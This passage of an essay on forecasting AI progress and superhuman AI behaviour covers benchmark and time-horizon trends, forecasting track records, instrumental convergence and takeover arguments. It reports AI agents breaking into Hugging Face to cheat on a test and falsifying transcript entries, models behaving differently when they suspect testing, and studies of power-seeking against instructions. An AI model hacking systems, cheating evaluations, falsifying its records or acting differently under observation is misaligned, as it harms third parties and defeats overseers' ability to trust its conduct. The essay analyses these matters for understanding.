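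Even on the first reading, the attack is a poor example of a capable agent reaching a known goal. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents expected, so they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they worked persistently and inventively to solve a problem that didn't exist. The medical AI with a mistaken model of the second drug would fail in a similar way.

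The evidence about motives also has limits. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which were so long that they relied on AI agents to read most of them. They couldn't question the internal model responsible for most of the activity. At least 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that an agent had falsified, although the ones the investigators found were small and easy to spot. OpenAI limited the inquiry to one week in July and to questions about the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Commenters on LessWrong complained that these limits excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern.

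### Models that suspect a test

The agents at Hugging Face knew they were taking a test, and this made them behave worse. Developers also worry that a model will behave better when it thinks someone is testing it than in ordinary use.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a model suspects a test in 96 of 100 scenarios and misbehaves in three of the 100. If suspicion makes no difference, we should expect it to misbehave about 3 percent of the time in use. But its rate without suspicion would be 75 percent if all three failures came from the four scenarios in which it suspected nothing, and might be zero if they all came from the other 96. Testers can examine those four scenarios separately, but four are far too few to give a reliable rate, and a model may suspect a test without mentioning it.

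Test results can still be reliable when a model suspects it is being tested, because a model that suspects tests everywhere, including in ordinary use, might behave equally well everywhere. This would no longer hold if the model learned to distinguish tests from ordinary use, and a more capable model would presumably be better at that. Greater capability could then make outcomes less predictable by weakening the evidence predictors use to infer what the model is trying to do.

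### Selected successes and selected surprises

People choose which cases to report. In August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems whose main results nobody had advanced for at least a decade, and said each solution had cost less than $2,000 in computing. Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, observed that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many other problems it had spent the same amount on without success. The newsletter Understanding AI guessed that the model had solved at most 1 to 5 percent of the conjectures OpenAI tried.

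Surprising events also get more attention than expected ones. If observers correctly predict agents' behavior in 9,900 of 10,000 tests, and journalists write only about the other 100, someone who knows only the news coverage might conclude that agents are unpredictable.

Two kinds of selection could make Vingean uncertainty seem real even if it weren't. Laboratories may publish mostly successes, which would make outcomes look more certain than they are, and people may remember mostly the surprising routes to success, which would make actions look less predictable than they are. The 2026 cases therefore can't establish how often a smarter agent's outcomes are predictable or how often its actions are unpredictable, although a single case can show that either is possible.

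Explanations made in hindsight can also mislead, because a story can fit the known facts and still be wrong. In July OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This was plausible, since agents had cheated on tests before. People also believed that only one or two agents had attacked the company, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). A month later, the investigators had replaced both the motive and the number. Anyone who had used the first account to show that the incident was predictable would have been wrong about why the agents attacked and how many took part.

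Fixing the problems in advance removes much of the selection. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a public list of unsolved problems, each with a program that can check a proposed solution, so anyone can see which remain unsolved. When Understanding AI checked the list, AI systems had solved 3 of the 50, mostly less interesting ones. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested AI systems on ten problems that had come up in the contributors' own research.

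The October release wasn't fixed in advance in this way, but OpenAI disclosed that it had posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, a success rate of about 9 percent. If a forecaster had known this rate beforehand and the problems had been independent, they could have predicted about 336 to 408 results with 95 percent confidence, while giving any particular problem only a 9 percent chance. But nobody knew the rate. The summer's guess of 1 to 5 percent would have implied 40 to 200 results, and the 45 percent success rate in another OpenAI announcement would have implied 1,800.

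## How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Most forecasts of AI progress try to predict numbers like OpenAI's success rate on its mathematics problems. They concern how capable AI will become, not what a capable agent will do. A chess fan might accurately predict the rating of next year's best engine and still be unable to predict its moves.

The reasons for confidence also differ, because no single agent steers AI progress the way Kasparov steers a chess game, though companies do work hard to raise particular test scores. We can still ask whether people have forecast broad measures of progress more accurately than single events or detailed sequences of events.

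### Training loss

Language models first learn by predicting text, a stage called pretraining. A model's loss is its average surprisal per token on text it hasn't seen, so a lower loss means better prediction. By 2020 researchers had found that loss falls along a smooth curve, called a power law, as developers use more computing:

L = a × C^(−b)

Here L is the loss, C is the amount of computing, and a and b are constants fitted to earlier models. (Many versions add another constant for the unpredictability of the text itself.) If b is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing lowers the loss by about 11 percent. A developer can train a few small models, extend the curve and estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying for it. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that loss can also be used to forecast how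 strong a model will be after pretraining.

The power law relates loss to computing, so forecasting the loss for a particular year also requires guessing how much computing developers will use and how efficiently they will use it. In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Extending the earlier line would have correctly predicted that the loss would keep falling, but at about a seventh of the actual rate.

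One explanation is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that several delayed improvements then arrived together. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, calls this the hypothesis to beat. If it is right, the power law may have held all along, and forecasts by date failed because outsiders didn't know when OpenAI would put its research and computing to use. The break may also be partly a measurement artifact, though Mowshowitz (2026), who reports this concern in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it. OpenAI admits its sample is small.

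Even a perfect forecast of loss would have left out most of what people want to know. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. When the loss broke its trend in 2026, two broad capability indexes stayed on theirs. METR researchers have suggested that models differ in how well they use additional output, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), but this is only a hypothesis.

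### The length of tasks

METR measures progress in a unit that is easier to interpret, the time tasks take skilled people. It estimates this time for each of more than a hundred software tasks, then fits a curve relating each model's success rate to task length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself usually works several times faster.

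*Review measuring AI ability to complete long software tasks* estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of 50 minutes in early 2025. METR found that the longest horizon had doubled about every seven months over this period. If the trend continued, AI would be able to complete tasks that take a person a month by some point between 2027 and 2031.

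Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes, and doubling that every seven months gives 6 hours and 40 minutes by November 2026. That month METR published an update in which models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling time as 3.6 months. If a work week is 40 hours, the horizon was six times as long as the old trend implied. METR had added longer tasks in the meantime, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain a gap this large. At the new pace, the horizon would reach a month's work around the middle of 2027, so METR's original range could still be right.

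Forecasters who knew about the speed-up weren't reliably more accurate than the old trend. In August 2025, Greenblatt (2025) looked back in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* on arguments for very fast progress that year, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by then. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. In early 2026, the essay *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year and forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not come by November, when horizons were still doubling every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

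Ajeya Cotra's forecasts appear to have erred in both directions within a few months. In January 2026, her median forecast for the longest time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, and she gave about a 20 percent chance that it would exceed 40 hours. METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and in March Cotra raised her guess to over 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). With a month of the year left, a horizon of about a work week (40 hours) would make her first median too low and her revision too high. However, METR doesn't test every model, and its estimates for strong models are very imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was 5.3 to 66 hours.

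Equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally difficult to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. There is also less evidence for how long the longest tasks take people. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had times measured on people, and the rest had estimates.

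Knowing a model's horizon also does little to help predict which tasks it will fail. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The 50 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of its success rate on most individual tasks, even though it describes the collection fairly well.

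### Benchmarks and ordinary work

The strongest criticism of these extrapolations concerns what they measure. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs in their own research work. Because METR hasn't measured every model, Naam converted scores on a broad capability index into time horizons. This gave a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80 percent reliability for the best models of September 2026. Naam puts that at 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes in the companies' own work.

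The size of the gap depends on that conversion, and some of the companies' internal tasks may be impossible for anyone. Anthropic, which has released less data, may also be ahead. But METR agrees that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work, because each is self-contained and a program can check the result. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. In its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A forecaster could therefore have predicted the trend in METR's tasks perfectly and still badly misjudged what work an employee could hand over to a machine.

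AI agents have improved at paid work, however. The Remote Labor Index measures how often they complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

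The best score rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months. In October 2025 a forecaster had only one set of results, so there was no trend to extend. Extending the trend is no easier now, because two more doublings would take the score past 100 percent. Even an accurate forecast of the typical leading model's score would have been only about half the best score.

### Olympiad gold and other milestones

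In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity, including AI. One question was when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The institute reports in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* that superforecasters had given this a 2.3 percent chance of happening by then, and experts in the field 8.6 percent. Their Brier scores on the question would be about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

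Both groups also underestimated language models' scores on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Over all four questions, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes, and the experts assigned 24.6 percent. One wrong belief about how fast language models would improve could have caused all four errors, so they are not independent.

The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies, so they weren't generally too cautious. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. On the 38 questions resolved so far, the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, so the superforecasters' larger error on AI was not typical of them. Their general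 record is a good reason to trust them on many subjects, but they weren't good judges of AI progress.

A later survey produced much more accurate forecasts of benchmark scores, over a much shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, forecast scores for the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the actual scores.

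| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the forecasts were almost exactly right, and the largest error was 20 points. Some respondents had an advantage that the starting scores don't reflect, because a new model, o3, had just raised the best result on FrontierMath to 24 percent and on SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7 percent.

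The same people did worse at forecasting AI's effects outside benchmarks. Their median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did. They gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk that its models could help people make biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. Epoch AI suggests that they did better on benchmarks because they had better data to extrapolate from.

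Some milestones also depend on choices that have little to do with capability. One survey question was whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, but OpenAI dropped the category, so the question had no answer. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions, rated its forecast of a backlash against data centers only partly right. The backlash became a campaign issue, but the forecast had also included an effect on the 2026 election results. Of the report's 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Because the report didn't state a probability for each one, these results can't show whether the forecasters were well calibrated.

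### A whole scenario

Each added detail makes a forecast less likely to come true in full. If a forecast has ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance given the steps before it, the whole forecast has only about an 11 percent chance of coming true. The forecast can still be useful if events follow roughly the same course at a different speed.

The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and AI goes from doing all of the company's coding to being superintelligent during 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", held up well enough that a reader who didn't check its date might have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable" history of the years since.

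In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the first months of the AI 2027 scenario with actual events. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and raised this to about 75 percent in July when more data came in. The best score on SWE-Bench Verified was 74.5 percent in mid-2025, below the predicted 85 percent. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the forecast, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than in the scenario.

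The overall figure depends heavily on how one calculates it. Averaging the individual predictions without first grouping them by subject gave 75 percent in February, and taking their median gave 84 percent. The growth in time horizons was either slightly ahead of schedule or at 66 percent of the predicted pace, because the graph published with the scenario contained an error and didn't match the authors' model. *Checking in on AI-2027*, by an outside reader, found that the predictions for August 2025 had come true in September.

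The AI Futures Project, grading its own scenario, judged that most of the descriptive predictions were on pace too, though these are easier to satisfy than numerical ones. For example, coding agents became more autonomous while remaining unreliable. The organisation acknowledges that one passage, on how companies train models to follow a written specification, described what was already true when the scenario appeared. The scenario also gave OpenBrain a lead of three to nine months over its rivals, whereas the organisation puts the real lead at no more than two months.

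### Ahead of schedule after all

Nine months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) changed their view of the timetable in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. METR had examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The update calculated that AI itself was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put actual progress five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4 percent.

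All the forecasters in the group now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI. Before the update, Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress of the group, had put the chance of reaching it before 2029 at 50 percent.

The evidence for the change is hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. The speed-up might also be a one-time boost. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning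 models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have had the same boost a year later, in which case the acceleration might not continue to feed on itself.

Lifland and colleagues do think they can make reasonable forecasts past the point where AI researchers surpass human ones, because their model includes the work that AI will do on its own successors, which a simple trend line ignores. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This forecast covers speed and dates, not what the superhuman researchers will discover. It also relies on the model that had made the November figure seem unlikely. To produce the new forecast, they kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's estimate, and they have not settled why the model had produced so few of them.

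### Trends or levels

Trends were arguably easier to forecast than particulars. Loss kept falling, time horizons kept growing exponentially, and the 2025 survey's benchmark forecasts were mostly close. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The tournament result is weaker support than it seems, because the rule did well partly on questions about slow-moving variables and rare events that didn't happen, and AI progress was neither slow nor rare.

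On the other reading, forecasters also got the levels wrong. They missed the olympiad result, underestimated revenue by almost half and did not foresee the 2026 acceleration. A growth rate that looks moderately wrong soon produces a large error in the level. Someone who expects a doubling every seven months and gets one every 3.6 months is off by a factor of three after one year and nine after two.

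On both readings, the direction of progress was easy to foresee, but its speed, on which most useful forecasts depend, was not. A standard correction for past underestimates wouldn't have worked, since forecasters overestimated scores on SWE-Bench Verified and Cotra's March revision probably overshot. Vaguer forecasts weren't always more accurate. A detailed scenario was more accurate about 2025 than superforecasters were about four test results, though the scenario was written months ahead and the superforecasters' predictions were made about three years ahead.

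The record is also short and partly a product of hindsight. METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, so the points from 2019 to 2024 show how well a curve fits the past, and only later points test a forecast. OpenAI published its losses after the acceleration had begun. Researchers also replace benchmarks that models have nearly mastered with ones that current models do poorly on, which makes rapid improvement more likely to show up. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, point out that nobody knows what time horizon would be enough for AI to replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite one would be.

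Accuracy on early questions may not carry over to later ones. In the 2022 tournament, the participants who did best on the resolved questions had no distinctive view of the long-term risks. Of the tournament's 172 questions, 134 were still open when the institute published these results, and the next group will resolve in 2030.

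## Which forecasts about superhuman AI can be defended

Knowing exactly when superhuman AI will arrive would not be enough to predict what it will do. Vinge suggested, with his phrase "opaque wall", that nobody could know anything about this. Several writers replied to him in 1998, and some of them found that claim harder to accept than the idea of superhuman AI.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that calling a world run by superhuman minds unknowable is a strong claim. It means that we know little about such a world and that nobody could find out more. People would then have no reason to try to make the change to it go well, because they couldn't tell which of their actions would help. The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 US presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence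 gave Clinton a much better chance. The economist Robin Hanson rejected the comparison between people trying to understand superhuman minds and goldfish trying to understand people. Goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and already know a good deal about minds unlike their own.

In an answer posted by Hanson (1998) in *Singularity*, Vinge softened his position, claiming only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances. Hanson was mostly satisfied that Vinge had never literally meant "unknowable". On the same mailing list, Finney (1998) compared people to ants, which can successfully predict some of what humans do. If Finney was right, we can still ask which things about a superhuman AI are simple enough for us to predict.

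### Exact plans and known goals

A forecast of the AI's exact plan is the hardest to defend. People can sometimes narrow the possibilities. A developer could run a second copy of the AI in advance, though the copy would have to face the same situation as the original. A security team could list the ways out of a building, but only the ones it can think of. In an example from Arbital, even tic-tac-toe stops being predictable if the program can turn its own circuits into a radio transmitter, get onto the internet and pay a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

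Detailed scenarios have the same weakness. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book by Yudkowsky and Soares, spends three chapters on a fictional AI called Sable that takes over the world. Kraus's review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), calls some of the details unrealistic. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, yet when intelligence agencies detect its cyberattacks, they always blame human hackers. In reality, investigators had already traced the attack on Hugging Face to the AI agents responsible by the time Claude models proved the hypothesis in November 2026. This mistake does little damage to the book's main argument, because the story is only an illustration, and someone who guesses Stockfish's moves wrongly can still be right to expect to lose.

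Success at a known goal is much easier to forecast than the actions that lead to it. If we know what an AI is trying to do, and it is far more capable than whatever stands in its way, we should expect it to succeed, just as we would expect Kasparov to beat a much weaker player. But the chess engine Leela's odds matches show that the outcome depends heavily on the size of the handicap. Bellot and colleagues also showed that an AI that makes good choices in training may not keep making them when the world changes.

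Bostrom thought in 1998 that a superintelligence's goal could often be known. He argued that it would have the values its builders chose unless they made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore list the values that influential people were likely to hold when it was built, and predict that the world would settle into whatever state best satisfied one of them. He found a superintelligence that wanted only to turn the universe into park benches implausible only because nobody would have a reason to build it. Even if we knew the goal, the forecast might be very coarse. For example, we might have no idea what arrangement of matter would create the most pleasure.

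Much of the later worry about AI comes from doubting that an AI will have its builders' values. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers, not by writing down its goals, and nobody can read its goals from those numbers.

### Common means to unknown goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and continued operation. If it is true, a forecaster can predict some of an agent's behaviour without knowing its goal. The best-known early statements of the thesis are by Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Bostrom in 2012. In one standard example, a robot that has to fetch coffee has a reason to keep operating, because it can't fetch the coffee if it no longer exists. In another, an AI that wants more paperclips has a reason to stop anyone from making it want fewer, because that would probably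 lead to fewer paperclips.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalizes the instrumental convergence thesis. An agent moves through a tree of choices and chance events to a final outcome, always choosing the branch with the highest expected value given its goals. A forecaster who knows nothing about those goals treats them as random, with no outcome favoured in advance. Something is a convergent means if it is worth pursuing under most of the goals drawn this way.

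Suppose one path lets the agent choose later between outcomes A and B, while the other leads only to C. The agent will take the first path unless it prefers C to both, so a forecaster who doesn't know its preferences should give the first path a probability of two in three. If the first path offered 99 outcomes instead of two, the probability would be 99 percent. An agent will therefore probably keep its options open. But the philosopher Dmitri Gallow has objected that random desires only bias an agent towards certain choices and don't guarantee them. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the thesis, concedes that knowing the direction of a motive without its strength gives "an incentive, not a prediction".

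Tarsney also proves that we can't always rank an agent's options by how much power they give it. For example, whether a billion dollars or the trust of a government gives an agent more power may depend on what it wants to do. Absolute power is the exception. An agent that could bring about any outcome would get its favourite, so it would have no reason to prefer less power, whatever its goal. Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. In this way, greater capability could make behaviour easier to predict. However, the proof assumes an agent that always maximizes expected value, and Tarsney doubts the usual argument that highly optimized agents must do so.

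An agent may never pursue something that would help it achieve its goals. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Most people pursue some money and power, but hardly anyone pursues total control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe works only if AI systems want that much power.

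People who expect AI systems to go that far usually think training will give them the wrong goals. Small examples are easy to find. One agent, rewarded when it saw few dry tomato plants, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. Thorstad replies that many such examples involve very simple systems. He told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. GPT-4o refused, giving sensible moral reasons.

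A model's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of what it would do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face evidently knew that cheating was against the rules but looked for a way to cheat anyway. Their behaviour was still very far from an attempt to control humanity, so Thorstad's point about degree holds.

Researchers have begun to test how often language models pursue such means against instructions. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models tasks on a computer and varied conditions such as whether anyone was monitoring them, how clear the instructions were and whether they could succeed honestly. The behaviour was rare across 1,680 attempts, but it appeared in most of the models. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3 percent of the cases, compared with the 20 percent expected from an even spread across models. Three tasks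 accounted for 84.9 percent of the cases.

If usefulness alone produced the behaviour, we would expect less difference between models. The results suggest that a good forecast needs to account for the particular model and task. They are limited evidence about an agent that could realistically gain great power, because none of these tasks offered that opportunity. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) similarly argues that the philosophical objections don't remove the safety concern but change what evidence is needed to support it.

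Even self-preservation, perhaps the most obvious convergent means, can't be reliably predicted for a particular agent. Some of the Hugging Face agents sacrificed themselves for the others, so a forecast that those agents would keep themselves running would have been wrong. Their sacrifice is still compatible with the instrumental convergence thesis, because an agent that shares a goal with others can leave them to finish the job.

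### Physical limits, economic limits and the air conditioner

Nielsen suggested working out what no AI could do. According to special relativity, anyone who could signal faster than light could also send messages into the past, so very probably no AI will do either. Theories we already have may imply other limits that no one has noticed yet. In 1982 two groups of physicists showed that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, using only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s.

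These forecasts hold however intelligent the AI is, but Nielsen admitted that they were arguably not very interesting. They don't help anyone predict what will happen to governments or jobs. Bostrom made a bolder forecast that a superintelligence would spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. Physics sets the maximum speed, but the expansion depends on the AI wanting more resources, so the forecast that it will expand is only as good as the case for instrumental convergence.

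Economic arguments address more interesting questions, but the limits they set are less certain. Hanson argued that faster or smarter thinking makes some kinds of production cheaper, which gives the economy a one-time jump in output but not necessarily a higher growth rate. Engineers also tend to make the easiest improvements first. Max More, another participant in the 1998 discussion, expected a superintelligence to need money, other people's cooperation and the results of slow experiments. These arguments assume that economies will keep working as they have so far, which a superhuman AI might change. Forecasters still disagree about whether the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 was a one-time jump of the kind Hanson described.

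It is hard to forecast even roughly what a superhuman AI's solution to a problem would look like. Arbital gives the example of an 11th-century reader who wants to cool a house. The reader could understand a plan to bring cold water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces, but wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. The machine compresses a gas, which heats it, then lets the gas lose that heat outdoors and expand, which makes it colder than the room. The reader doesn't know the relation between pressure and temperature that makes this work. Yudkowsky has added that even 11th-century people who built the machine from detailed plans would be surprised when cold air came out.

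Mathematicians could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture overnight because they already knew all the rules it used. An 11th-century reader of an air conditioner's design would first have to learn some physics. Hanson saw little reason to think that more capable minds would have concepts they couldn't explain to us in the same way. The reader could also learn that the air conditioner works by standing in front of it, but people can't test a plan this way if they have to approve it in advance and can't undo it.

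The example is a warning against assuming that a superhuman AI can't do something just because we can't think of a way, but it doesn't support assuming that the AI can do anything. Many things that were impossible in the 11th century are still impossible, such as building a wheel that turns forever without fuel.

### The objection from new knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that it is logically impossible to predict the future course of history. His reasoning was that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict scientifically what people will discover, because anyone who knew tomorrow's discoveries today would already have made them. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes this argument from Popper's 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*.

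The physicist David Deutsch makes a similar argument in *Against Bayesianism*, an interview with the podcaster Joe Walker. Someone forecasting energy production in 1900 would have left out nuclear power, because scientists had only just discovered radioactivity and didn't know it could be a source of energy. Even a forecaster who knew about nuclear power might have wrongly predicted that it would replace fossil fuels and prevent global warming, because they would not have foreseen the environmental movement that later opposed it.

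*why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* criticizes the *AI 2027* scenario for extrapolating the growth of knowledge from current trends, using Popper's argument that this growth can't be predicted. But the scenario's numbers for 2025 were roughly right, though somewhat early, and forecasting them didn't require knowing which ideas would produce the progress.

Another objection is that Popper's argument proves less than it seems to. Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* argues that, by definition, we don't have knowledge we will only gain later, but this doesn't prove that such knowledge exists. Similarly, a professor can't prove that students will fail some questions by saying that nobody knows the answers they don't know. The article treats the claim that future discoveries will affect history as a reasonable guess, not a logical truth. It also notes that some people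 foresaw television without knowing how to build one.

A more direct reply is that we can predict Kasparov will beat a novice, even though he may find an idea during the game that nobody has had before. One defender of Deutsch has answered that chess programs only calculate and don't create knowledge. But Kasparov does create knowledge, and so does a novelist who can predict finishing a book before working out the whole plot. The defender accepted that small amounts of new knowledge in limited areas can be predictable, but denied that this tells us much about large-scale forecasts.

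New knowledge makes an outcome uncertain when it could push events in several directions, as nuclear physics did once governments, companies and protesters all responded to it. New knowledge can make an outcome more certain if one agent makes most of the discoveries and uses them all for the same purpose. Which case better describes superhuman AI depends largely on whether people and other AI systems also make discoveries.

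Popper allowed predictions of what will happen under given conditions. Deutsch also accepts forecasts that rest on a good explanation, such as an estimate of the chance that a rock from the asteroid belt will hit the Earth. He rejects the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, because he thinks nobody has an explanation that could produce such a number.

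### The "easy call"

Yudkowsky and Soares think they have a good explanation for a much more confident forecast, that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. They don't claim to know when or how this would happen, but they consider the outcome "an easy call".

Forecasting that a superintelligence will cause human extinction is like betting on Kasparov without knowing his moves. But a novice who bets on Kasparov knows that he is trying to win, while nobody knows what a future superintelligence will be trying to do. The forecast therefore depends on the premise that training will give the AI strange aims its developers never intended. It also requires that those aims exclude human survival and that the AI can overcome all opposition.

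If each premise had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 51 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be about 86 percent. Multiplying these probabilities makes sense because no superintelligence is working to make the premises true. Multiplying in every step of the AI's takeover as well would be a mistake, because a superintelligence that was trying to take over would respond to setbacks, as Kasparov does, and could still succeed after several plans had failed.

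### What the AI would want

Yudkowsky and Soares support the premise about what the AI wants by comparing training with evolution. Evolution favoured ancestors who survived and reproduced, but produced people who crave ice cream. They argue that training may likewise reward helpful behaviour but produce an AI with other drives, which lead to helpful behaviour during training but will lead to different behaviour when the AI has more power.

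Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the AI company Mechanize, dispute this comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They point out that evolution can only change genes, which contain nothing of what an animal learns during its life. Training adjusts every parameter of a neural network directly, so they think a human upbringing is a closer comparison. You can predict that someone who grows up in a culture where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will probably think so too. Kraus adds that no engineer was watching evolution, ready to pause it and test the results.

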